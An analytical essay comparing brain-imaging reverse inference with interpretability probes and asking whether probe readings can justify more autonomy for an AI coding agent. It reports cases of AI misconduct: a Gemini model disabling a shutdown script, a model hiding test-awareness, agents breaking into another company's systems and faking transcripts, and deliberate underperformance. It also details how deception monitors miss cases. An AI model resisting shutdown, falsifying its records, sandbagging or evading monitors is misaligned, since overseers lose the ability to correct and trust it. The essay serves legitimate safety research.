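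In 2009, Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson trained a classifier on scans of people doing eight different tasks, then used it to tell which task other people were doing. It was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. This is close to the test that Farah had proposed for the team that scanned voters. In 2013, Poldrack and others extended the method to 26 comparisons between conditions and got more than half of them right.

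These accuracies give rough Bayes factors. If the eight-task decoder's errors are spread evenly across the seven wrong tasks, it names a given task in 80% of scans of people doing that task and in 2.9% of other scans.

| Signal | Bayes factor if present | Bayes factor if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in Broca's area, as a sign of language | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Decoder names a given task out of 8 (80% accuracy) | 28 | 0.21 |
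| Decoder names a given comparison out of 26 (50% accuracy) | 25 | 0.51 |

A positive result from the decoders is far better evidence than activity in a single area. A negative result is also more informative than a lack of activity in a single area, though much less so with 26 options, because the decoder then misses half of the real cases.

All of this assumes that the person is doing one of the tasks on the list. Someone playing a trust game in the scanner would still get one of the eight labels. Poldrack and Yarkoni acknowledge that high accuracies in such studies are due largely to the small number of candidates. They add that in 2016 unconstrained decoding of mental states was closer to fiction than to science.

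Naming a task is also easier than naming the mental processes it involves. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) tried to identify those processes in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*. They pooled 30 studies with 837 participants, 196 experimental conditions and almost 7,000 brain activity maps, and described each condition with terms from a shared vocabulary, such as "faces", "right hand" and "calculation". The first layer of their decoder makes simple classifications, such as whether a map looks more like seeing faces or seeing places. The second layer combines these results and predicts separately whether each term applies. Unlike the eight-task decoder, it can therefore predict that none of them applies.

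The team repeatedly trained the decoder on 27 of the studies and tested it on the other three. It nearly always assigned the right terms to tasks that were not in its training data, and it beat both Neurosynth and two standard types of decoder. This test is much stronger evidence that a decoder generalises than a test on new people doing a familiar task. However, the decoder did better on new people than on new studies, which suggests that it had partly learned features specific to particular experiments. It was poor at recognising when people were looking at digits, and it covered almost no higher-level mental processes because too few of the 30 studies had included them.

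### Prediction without explanation

A decoder can be right for reasons that have little to do with how the brain performs a task. The philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject the "decoder's dictum", the rule that if a classifier can extract information from a pattern of brain activity, the pattern represents that information. The classifier, like a probe on an AI model, may use information that the system never uses. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* adds the practical objection that the boundary a classifier draws between two conditions varies from one training run to the next, so its weights are a poor guide to which parts of the brain perform the task.

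In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf distinguishes predictive from functional reverse inference. Predictive reverse inference requires only that brain activity be a reliable sign of a mental process, while functional reverse inference also requires that the activity carry out the process. Doctors use biomarkers predictively. A1C, a blood measure, indicates diabetes whether or not it helps cause the disease. Similarly, Weiskopf writes, a brain signature of deception might be highly predictive without tracking how the brain produces the intention to deceive.

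Weiskopf's shorter piece, *What Decoding Can't Do*, gives three reasons why successful prediction does not establish function. First, classifiers pick up activity far from the process in question. In one study, researchers could decode reward and punishment processing from 30% of all voxels, spread over almost every major part of the brain. Second, researchers can tune a classifier for accuracy, and the resulting weights may make less biological sense. Third, a classifier does not distinguish causes from effects, since it works equally well in either direction.

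Varoquaux and colleagues have a partial answer to the first of these problems. When people look at pictures and press a button, a decoder may give weight to the motor areas only to subtract the effect of the button press. The team therefore kept only voxels that both helped the decoder and became active in an ordinary forward analysis. This removes the motor areas from a map of vision, but it can't remove an area that becomes active because of a mental process without contributing to it, since such an area passes both tests.

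Others reply that prediction is valuable in itself. Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall have urged psychologists to at least sometimes set aside the search for causal mechanisms, and Weiskopf agrees that psychology and neuroscience have a disappointing record of real-world prediction. He also grants that decoders can be excellent at inferring which process a person is carrying out. That seems sufficient for someone who only wants to know whether a state is present.

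An accurate decoder is enough, even without an explanation of why it works, as long as the sign it reads and the state it infers occur together. A fever usually accompanies an infection, but a patient who has taken paracetamol can have the infection without the fever. A doctor knows this because she understands what the drug does. A researcher who doesn't know why a decoder works can't say in advance when it would fail. Explanation therefore matters for prediction too, particularly when someone wants to rely on the decoder in an untested setting.

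*Mental state decoders* (2024), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, argues that fMRI decoders can't separate the brain's mechanisms from their by-products. It also argues that decoders are unfit for real-world decisions, and probably always will be, for logical and ethical reasons. It concludes that the time and money spent on decoding would do more good elsewhere in science.

The second claim is too sweeping if it covers every practical use of a brain scan. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, a review of consumer research by Cao and Reimann (2020), describes an experiment in which people's ratings of songs did not predict sales, but activity in their ventral striatum correlated with the number of copies sold. Weiskopf cites similar results for anti-smoking campaigns and crowdfunding. But these studies forecast what a population will do, which does not require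 knowing what any one listener felt, so they do not resolve doubts about judging an individual's state of mind. Varoquaux and his co-authors likewise say that their method works at the population level and does not address decoding individual brains.

### Decoding in 2025 and 2026

Decoders have continued to improve. In *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue that existing decoders often learn spurious correlations specific to one recording. Their decoder assumes that the shape of the cortex constrains how activity spreads across it. On four sets of recordings, they trained it on some participants and tested it on others without adjustment, and it was more accurate on average than three rival decoders. It also handled drift in brain signals over time. In speech recordings made over 208 days from electrodes on the surface of the brain, the average similarity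 between sessions rose from 0.39 in the decoder's first-stage representation of the signals to 0.80 in its final one.

Those four tests offered between two and five possible answers, such as five emotional states, so the caution about short lists still applies. In more open-ended parts of the study, the decoder used scans of people following stories in several languages to produce text that matched the original meaning better than an earlier system's text did. It also reconstructed pictures that people were looking at or imagining. This goes well beyond telling faces from houses, but decoding what a story is about is different from finding out whether the listener believes it.

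Recent work outside the decoding laboratories still relies on the 2006 critique. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), an article on legal and ethical questions, applies it to decoding, and *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) applies it to a portable method that measures blood oxygen with light. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) uses it against Greene's research into moral dilemmas, arguing that brain areas with many functions can't show whether a judgment came from emotion or from reasoning. This objection applies only to the scans, so critics would need a separate one for the response times that Poldrack counted in Greene's favour.

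Poldrack's objection that brain areas are weakly selective is now somewhat less serious, because a whole pattern of activity can be far more selective than a single area. His account of what determines how strongly a reading supports a conclusion still holds. A decoder with a Bayes factor of 28 among eight tasks may have a much lower one among eighty, or when the person is doing something that isn't one of the listed tasks. The prior probability also still matters.

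Researchers also still need better categories. Varoquaux's atlas includes terms such as "left foot" and "language", but not "trust" or "deception". The team notes that recording which hand or foot a person moved is fairly easy, whereas experts often disagree about whether a task involves a complex process such as holding something in working memory. Until researchers agree on which scans show a person trusting someone, they can't count how often a decoder for trust is right.

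## Three views on letting internal readings decide an AI system's autonomy

AI researchers disagree about how much of this history applies to probes. Some think probes have the same problems Poldrack described, which would mean that a probe can't support a decision to give an AI system more autonomy. Others think a model is so much easier to study than a brain that readings could eventually support such decisions. A third view is that readings are good enough to catch problems and justify tighter restrictions, but that a probe detecting no problem is no reason to loosen them.

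Few of these researchers have written directly about autonomy. They mostly discuss what a finding inside a model proves, so applying their arguments to the company with the coding agent requires some inference.

### The sceptical view

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. At a significance threshold of one in twenty, 10,000 voxels of noise would produce about 500 false positives.

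*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares that period of brain imaging with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Interpretability researchers have got plausible findings even from networks with random weights. A statistical correction removes the simplest errors of this kind. The paper's central argument is that, even after the correction, several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

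Suppose that in the company's training transcripts, the model was playing a character whenever it lied. A probe that detects lying and a probe that detects role-play would be equally accurate on those transcripts, so the company doesn't know which one it has. Its agent never role-plays at work, so a role-play probe wouldn't flag anything the agent did, even if it lied.

This example assumes that each possibility has a probability of 0.5, that a real deception probe misses 10% of deceptive transcripts, and that neither probe raises false alarms. The chance of a quiet reading is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 if the agent is deceptive, and 1 if it is honest. A quiet reading therefore has a Bayes factor of 0.55, compared with 0.1 if the company knew it had the right probe. If the prior probability that the agent is deceptive is 10%, one quiet reading lowers it to 5.8% instead of 1.1%.

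A month of readings with no sign of deception would hardly lower the probability, because a role-play probe would miss a thousand deceptive transcripts as easily as one. The factor can't fall below 0.5, or the probability below 5.3%. Higher accuracy on the same kind of transcript wouldn't lower these limits.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, think neuroscience and AI interpretability have made the same mistakes in the same order. Neuroscientists first tried to explain how the brain represents objects by pointing to single cells that respond to them, such as face cells. They then turned to patterns across many cells, and later to how those patterns change over time. Researchers studying image-recognition networks also began with single units that seemed to detect objects, then found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to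 its importance for the task. Hu and colleagues separate three questions: whether information is present in a network, whether the network uses it, and what job it does there. A probe's accuracy is evidence only about the first. They think researchers can close these gaps, and they propose a procedure for doing so, so the sceptical conclusion about permissions goes further than their own argument.

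Sceptics also doubt the labels used to test probes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, gives the example of a stick insect, which is adapted to cause false beliefs but is not a strategic deceiver. To call a model a strategic deceiver, researchers need to know what it believes and how it would have acted in other situations. Some prompts seem to change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts what it wrote elsewhere may be honest both times. As with a decoder for trust, researchers can't count a probe's misses without agreed labels.

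This argument may apply too widely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that many explanations also fit a model's outward behaviour, and the same is true of people. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke imagines a mind-reader who knows German and looks into the brain of someone who doesn't. By combining the brain's responses to letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever this person sees a German verb, even though the person can't recognise verbs. A powerful enough probe can find concepts in a model in the same way. But Goedecke also observes that very few people treat such worries as a reason to stop interpreting humans.

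A sceptic can answer that the company has other evidence. For a month, its staff have approved or refused the agent's actions outside the sealed-off copy, and nobody needs a theory of lying or belief to see from their records what it tried to do. But those records are weak evidence of what the agent would do unchecked, which was the reason for wanting a probe.

### The optimistic view

Optimists reply that neuroscientists had these problems because there are many experiments they can't run on a brain. A developer can produce thousands of lies told without role-play, and the lying probe and the role-play probe will score those lies differently. To check whether the model uses the signal, the developer can strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model lies more or less. Goedecke wouldn't trust any pattern that hasn't passed this kind of test.

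Developers can also build test cases called model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as a hidden goal. They can then run the kind of blind test that Farah proposed for brain scans, and on a large scale. Suppose a developer trains 300 models with hidden goals, mixes them with ordinary ones, and the detector finds all 300. A detector that missed 1% of such models would have only a 5% chance of finding them all (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So the miss rate is probably below 1%, and if false alarms are rare, a reading that shows no hidden goal has a Bayes factor of about 0.01 or less, compared with 0.88 for an inactive Broca's area.

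The best-known statement of this hope is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wants a "brain scan" for AI that has a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would use it roughly as doctors use MRI, scanning a model, treating the problem and scanning again. Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would make this possible within 5 to 10 years, and he said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

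His reason for looking inside is that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when the behaviour in question is deceit. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. His reason for optimism is what researchers had already managed:

- In one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, they found more than 30 million features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to a concept. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.
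- They amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.
- They traced some of a model's intermediate steps. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".
- One team planted a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

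Amodei expects such scans to be a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models, though he doesn't claim that one exists yet. He thought it too early for governments to require one because nobody could say what the law should ask for. He also writes that future systems will have so much autonomy that it would be "basically unacceptable" to know nothing about how they work, which makes some understanding a condition for autonomy. He doesn't say that a model with a clean scan should work with less supervision, so the claim that a clean scan could be sufficient for more autonomy extends his argument.

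*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar case. It argues that without a reliable way to detect deception, it is hard to know whether a model's good behaviour in tests reflects its real dispositions, and that reading internal states looks more promising for detecting deception than monitoring outputs. It also raises the more ambitious possibility that detectors could help to produce honest models as well as catch dishonest ones, but this depends on the detectors holding up under adversarial pressure.

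The optimists' best evidence comes from goals that researchers planted. A detector that finds 300 planted goals out of 300 could still miss one that arose by itself in training, which might look different from the inside. Changing activations also gives weaker evidence than it seems to, because the effect depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on what the altered part does. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, whereas the song recovered after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits further along. In language models, later parts can also partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one.

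### The one-way view

Suppose a probe catches only 40% of an agent's deceptive actions, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and one action in a hundred is deceptive. An alarm raises the probability of deception from 1% to 29%, which is ample reason to stop the agent and investigate. If there is no alarm, the probability falls only from 1% to 0.6%, which provides almost no reassurance.

A false alarm also does less harm than a permission granted by mistake. The alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while the permission can lead to the company losing its customer database. An alarm doesn't have to be right about the model's mental state, because a person can investigate and find that the agent was merely confused, but nobody investigates when a reading raises no alarm.

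In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that near-complete understanding still felt far out of reach but that very incomplete understanding had already been useful. They now judge their methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for what they ultimately want to achieve. One such task is extracting a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who wrote the paper on deception detectors, are among this paper's eight authors, so the sceptical and one-way views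 come partly from the same people.

The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it was good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the activations associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Examining the model's internal states had shown that the earlier test results were falsely reassuring, and the one-way view recommends using readings for this purpose.

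DeepMind's team doesn't require readings of a model's internal states, either. When the company's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability". His interviewer, Wiblin, connected this to autonomy, saying that nobody can tell which models, if any, to trust with authority such as operating military equipment.

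Nanda still wants to use readings as one of several layers of defence. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as arguing that a layer adds value if it has some signal and is "de-correlated" from the others. Suppose a reviewer who reads an agent's written output misses 20% of deceptions and a probe misses 60%. If their misses are independent, 12% of deceptions get past both, but if the probe misses everything the reviewer misses, 20% do.

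That second layer is becoming more important. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor what they write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, 3 December 2026), explains that the written reasoning may become less informative because more of the models' thinking may happen internally as they grow more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

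Models may also tamper with what they write. Henry describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, which has proved difficult. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

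*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation pattern into a description in ordinary English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers backed up their audit findings with other methods. A plain English description is easier to understand than a probe's score, but it still depends on a reverse inference.

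The rule that readings may restrict an AI system's autonomy but never expand it is inferred from the DeepMind and Anthropic teams' doubts about guarantees and reliability. Neither team has stated it. Henry, who builds probes, comes close to it by saying that "a sensor isn't a verdict".

One reader of DeepMind's post objected to the pragmatic turn, arguing that researchers who consider only work that could produce useful results within ten years will miss the fundamental discoveries, which nobody can plan for. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and want part of the field to continue basic research. If only a deep understanding of models could justify giving them more autonomy, and few people are working toward it, the one-way view may remain correct for longer than it had to.

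### Where the views part

The company's decision to extend its agent's permissions depended on five claims. The entries below apply each view's arguments to them.

| Claim | Sceptical view | Optimistic view | One-way view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal marks the state | Doubtful, because other explanations fit equally well | Developers can test it on new transcripts | True often enough to raise an alarm |
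| The state is real | Doubtful for beliefs and deception | Developers can plant a state and look for it | People can investigate after an alarm |
| The model acts on it | A probe's accuracy doesn't show this | Developers can test it by changing activations | An alarm is useful even if this is false |
| The finding holds outside the test | No, since rival explanations diverge on new cases | Yes, after enough varied tests | Not safe to assume for a quiet reading |
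| The finding justifies the permission | No | Eventually, if detectors miss very little | No, but an alarm justifies a restriction |

Sceptics and optimists disagree mostly about the first three claims, and experiments can narrow that disagreement. If detectors kept passing blind tests on traits that their designers had never seen, sceptics would have to revise their view. The dispute between optimists and holders of the one-way view is harder to settle, because it concerns how much a detector misses in untested situations and how much it can be allowed to miss. The acceptable miss rate depends on what the system would be permitted to do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task.

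The one-way view is also difficult to follow in practice. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, two stages of automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, the probes check every token the model produces and pass on anything worrying. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes similar systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind for catching misuse, in which a probe selects what a more compute-intensive language model will examine. If the probe flags nothing, the language model may never examine the exchange, so the probe's reading has already slightly reduced supervision of the AI system.

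The coding company could end up in the same position. If it lets its agent work through the weekend only because a monitor is running, it is relying on the absence of alerts, whatever its official policy. To follow the one-way view consistently, it would have to grant only the permissions it would still grant if the probe didn't work at all.

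## Whether a probe responds to one state or to many

An alarm from a deception probe is weaker evidence of deception the more often other things set it off. For Broca's area, Poldrack counted how often the region was active in comparisons that had nothing to do with language. The equivalent for a probe is to count its alarms on many kinds of honest text.

### How confounds get into the training data

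A probe learns whatever separates the deceptive transcripts from the honest ones. If the two sets also differ in some other way, called a confound, the probe can use that difference and score just as well in training. Confounds usually come from how researchers collect the lies.

| Confound | How it gets into the training data | What the probe may then flag |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The lies are about scandals and the honest answers about geography | An honest answer about a scandal |
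| Tone | The model writes its lies in a smoother or more evasive style | Honest marketing copy |
| Role-play | Researchers get lies by giving the model a character to play | Fiction and games |
| Instructions to lie | Only the prompts for the deceptive half ask for lies | An honest answer that ignores such a prompt |
| Length | Lies come with a cover story, while honest answers are short | Any long answer |

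The length of a response can affect a probe's reading even when researchers average the activations over the whole response, because activations late in a text may differ from those near its start.

Researchers can remove several of these confounds with instruction pairs. In the standard pair from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Both continue with the same statement, such as one about the blue whale. The researchers drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true. Topic, tone and length are then identical. Only the instruction differs, so strictly speaking, the probe learns to detect which instruction the model has read.

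This probe still flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. On the dataset this question came from, which puts models under pressure to misstate facts they know, the probe's AUROC was 0.374. This means that if you pair an honest answer with a lie at random, the probe scores the honest answer as more deceptive about 63% of the time.

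Wording can also be a confound. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that falsely deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. An honest denial can use the same words. The team built one detector from role-play by subtracting the average activations for honest characters from those for characters who hide their knowledge. On Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

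Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials, so the detector flagged 6.4% of honest answers. An alarm had a Bayes factor of almost 14 in favor of lying. But if we already know the reply is a denial, the factor can't exceed about 1.05, because the detector flagged 95% of honest denials. That limit holds even if it flagged every lying denial. The area that responded to print in the invented reading example had the same weakness. A rule that checks whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, had an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset.

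Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. Its scores on new replies can still depend on their wording, so the team also tested it on 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all consisted of the same sentence. Its AUROC there was 0.793, and only 2.5% of randomly chosen directions scored above 0.733. It also scored above the equivalent cutoff on a Mistral model and narrowly on a Qwen model, but not on a Gemma model, where the team had only 34 lies to test. However, a text classifier could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the detector may be responding to the topic of the questions.

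### Probes on untrained networks

If some random directions reach 0.733, beating 0.5 is weak evidence that a probe has found anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after the fish in the scanner, makes a similar point with whole networks. The paper gave BERT, a small language model, random weights, so that the model had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones still did better than chance.

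This is less strange than apparent emotion in a dead fish, because a random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it. A sentence containing "awful" still produces different numbers from one containing "wonderful", and the probe can learn which numbers go with which label. The ability to classify the sentences comes from training the probe, though a reader might attribute it to the network.

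John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. To check a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The random labels have no meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. If a probe gets 95% of the real labels right but can also get 90% of the random ones, its success is little evidence about the network. A score of only 60% on the random labels would mean that the activations make the real labels easier to find.

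A control task keeps the network and changes the labels, whereas *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes keeping the labels and randomising the network. Researchers train one probe on the real network and one on each of B randomised copies, then calculate

p = (1 + number of copies on which the probe does at least as well) / (B + 1)

The authors used 20 copies. The lowest possible p is then 1/21, or 0.048, so a probe passes at the usual level of 0.05 only if it beats all 20. They applied the test to three kinds of probe:

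- **Film reviews.** With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random copies, although the later layers came closer.
- **Parts of speech.** Only probes on the middle layers passed, and their advantage over random copies was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the commonest label.
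- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The copies kept the trained model's embeddings, which are the numbers that stand for each token as it enters the network. The embeddings already contained some geography, but the final layers still beat the random copies.

The film-review result shows that a probe's accuracy on this task, with this much data, was poor evidence that BERT has information about sentiment, though BERT may still have it.

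The paper that introduced this test calls it "a very low bar". A role-play probe that the company mistook for a deception probe would probably pass, because a trained model can represent role-play in ways that a random network can't. Randomising the network exposes probes that found nothing the model had learned, but to find out whether a probe has learned the wrong thing, researchers need honest examples that contain the suspected confound, such as role-play.

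### Sixteen kinds of deception

A probe could also be selective for deception in general or for only one kind of it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses a list of 16 kinds from a 1991 book, including white lies, bluffs, concealment, forgery and hoaxes. A language model wrote a pair of instructions for each kind. The pair for concealment has one instruction to be open about the basis for claims and another to hide it. The researchers trained a probe on each pair, using the model Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own answers.

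The standard honest-or-deceptive probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the scores, and the best of 16 probes will score well partly by luck.

They therefore generated a new dataset for each kind of deception, with different wording from the training instructions. The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases. If the 16 probes had ranked at random, this would have happened in about three. So matching helps, but in half the cases at least three other probes did better than the matched one. The matched probe beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases.

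The probes also formed groups whose scores rose and fell together. One group contained the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. Probes for bluffing, concealment and four other behaviours formed a looser group, and those for backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence formed another. Probes for harmless behaviour, such as joking or role-play, grouped separately, which suggests that the deception probes share something related to deception.

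The probe for counterfeits matched none of the others. This is odd, because its instruction, to make up fake sources or evidence, is very close to the forgery instruction, to fabricate details or evidence. Some of the grouping may therefore reflect how the instructions were worded.

The researchers conclude that their probes detect an intent to deceive. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. But these probes learn to tell the instructions apart, so changing the instructions changes the target. The instructions would therefore matter more than the facts whether a probe detects an intention or just a trace of the instruction in the model's activations.

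A few overlapping signals would explain these results better than a single state called deception or 16 separate states, neither of which fits. Poldrack made a similar complaint about BrainMap's broad headings.

The company with the coding agent should care more about how well a probe detects the kind of deception it fears than about the probe's average score. If it worries that the agent might deliberately do poor work, the relevant dataset is the one of models underperforming on purpose. On that dataset, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.518, which is close to guessing, and the best specialised probe reached only 0.657. A low reading from either would be weak evidence that the agent was doing its best. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information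 to separate the labelled examples, but the company would need examples of the deception it fears to train such a probe, and these probes may rely on confounds in their own datasets.

### Features with the wrong labels

Researchers can also let a program find a model's categories instead of choosing a category in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands or millions. Another language model then labels each feature based on a sample of passages in which the feature is active, so the labels may be wrong.

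Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked such labels in the model Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". One labelled as exposure to hazards activated on a photographer's exposure settings, and one labelled "Morocco" activated on other words containing "mor".

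Another coffee feature did much better, firing on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. It sits in layer 18 of 32, while the coffin feature sits in layer 29. Spelling may matter more than meaning near the output, just before the model produces a token. Ronge and his co-authors chose their examples by hand, so they can't say how common such errors are.

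The faulty feature might still be good evidence of coffee in ordinary text, where coffee comes up more often than coffins, but it wouldn't be at a funeral director's office. If the feature's label leaves out coffins, readers can't tell from it that the feature is less reliable there.

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested labels of this kind more systematically. The team picked the 100 features that best separated worked solutions from ordinary web text, as other researchers had done to identify "reasoning" features. Worked solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "let", so the team inserted a few of the words most closely associated with each feature into unrelated text. This made 45% to 90% of the features significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

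The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had passed. To activate each feature, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. It also paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

This standard is much stricter than Poldrack's. The language model had up to ten rounds to find three exceptions of each kind. A feature that fires on 90% of reasoning and 5% of other text would have a Bayes factor of 18, yet it could easily fail this test. Ma and colleagues have shown that the label "reasoning" is inaccurate for these features, but a feature with an inaccurate label can still provide evidence of reasoning.

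Researchers often score a label by having a language model use it to predict where a feature will be active, but this doesn't reliably expose the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in larger models, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones. Many features from the random networks responded to a single token, which is easy to describe. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, but the score doesn't measure that range.

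### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

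According to a summary in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Other studies support parts of his case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire.

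*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns John the Evangelist.

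A neuron can have a single, describable function and still respond to more than one state, so reverse inference from it would be unreliable. Someone who sees the V-shape neuron fire doesn't know whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and someone who sees the John neuron fire can't tell whether the subject is hacking or scripture.

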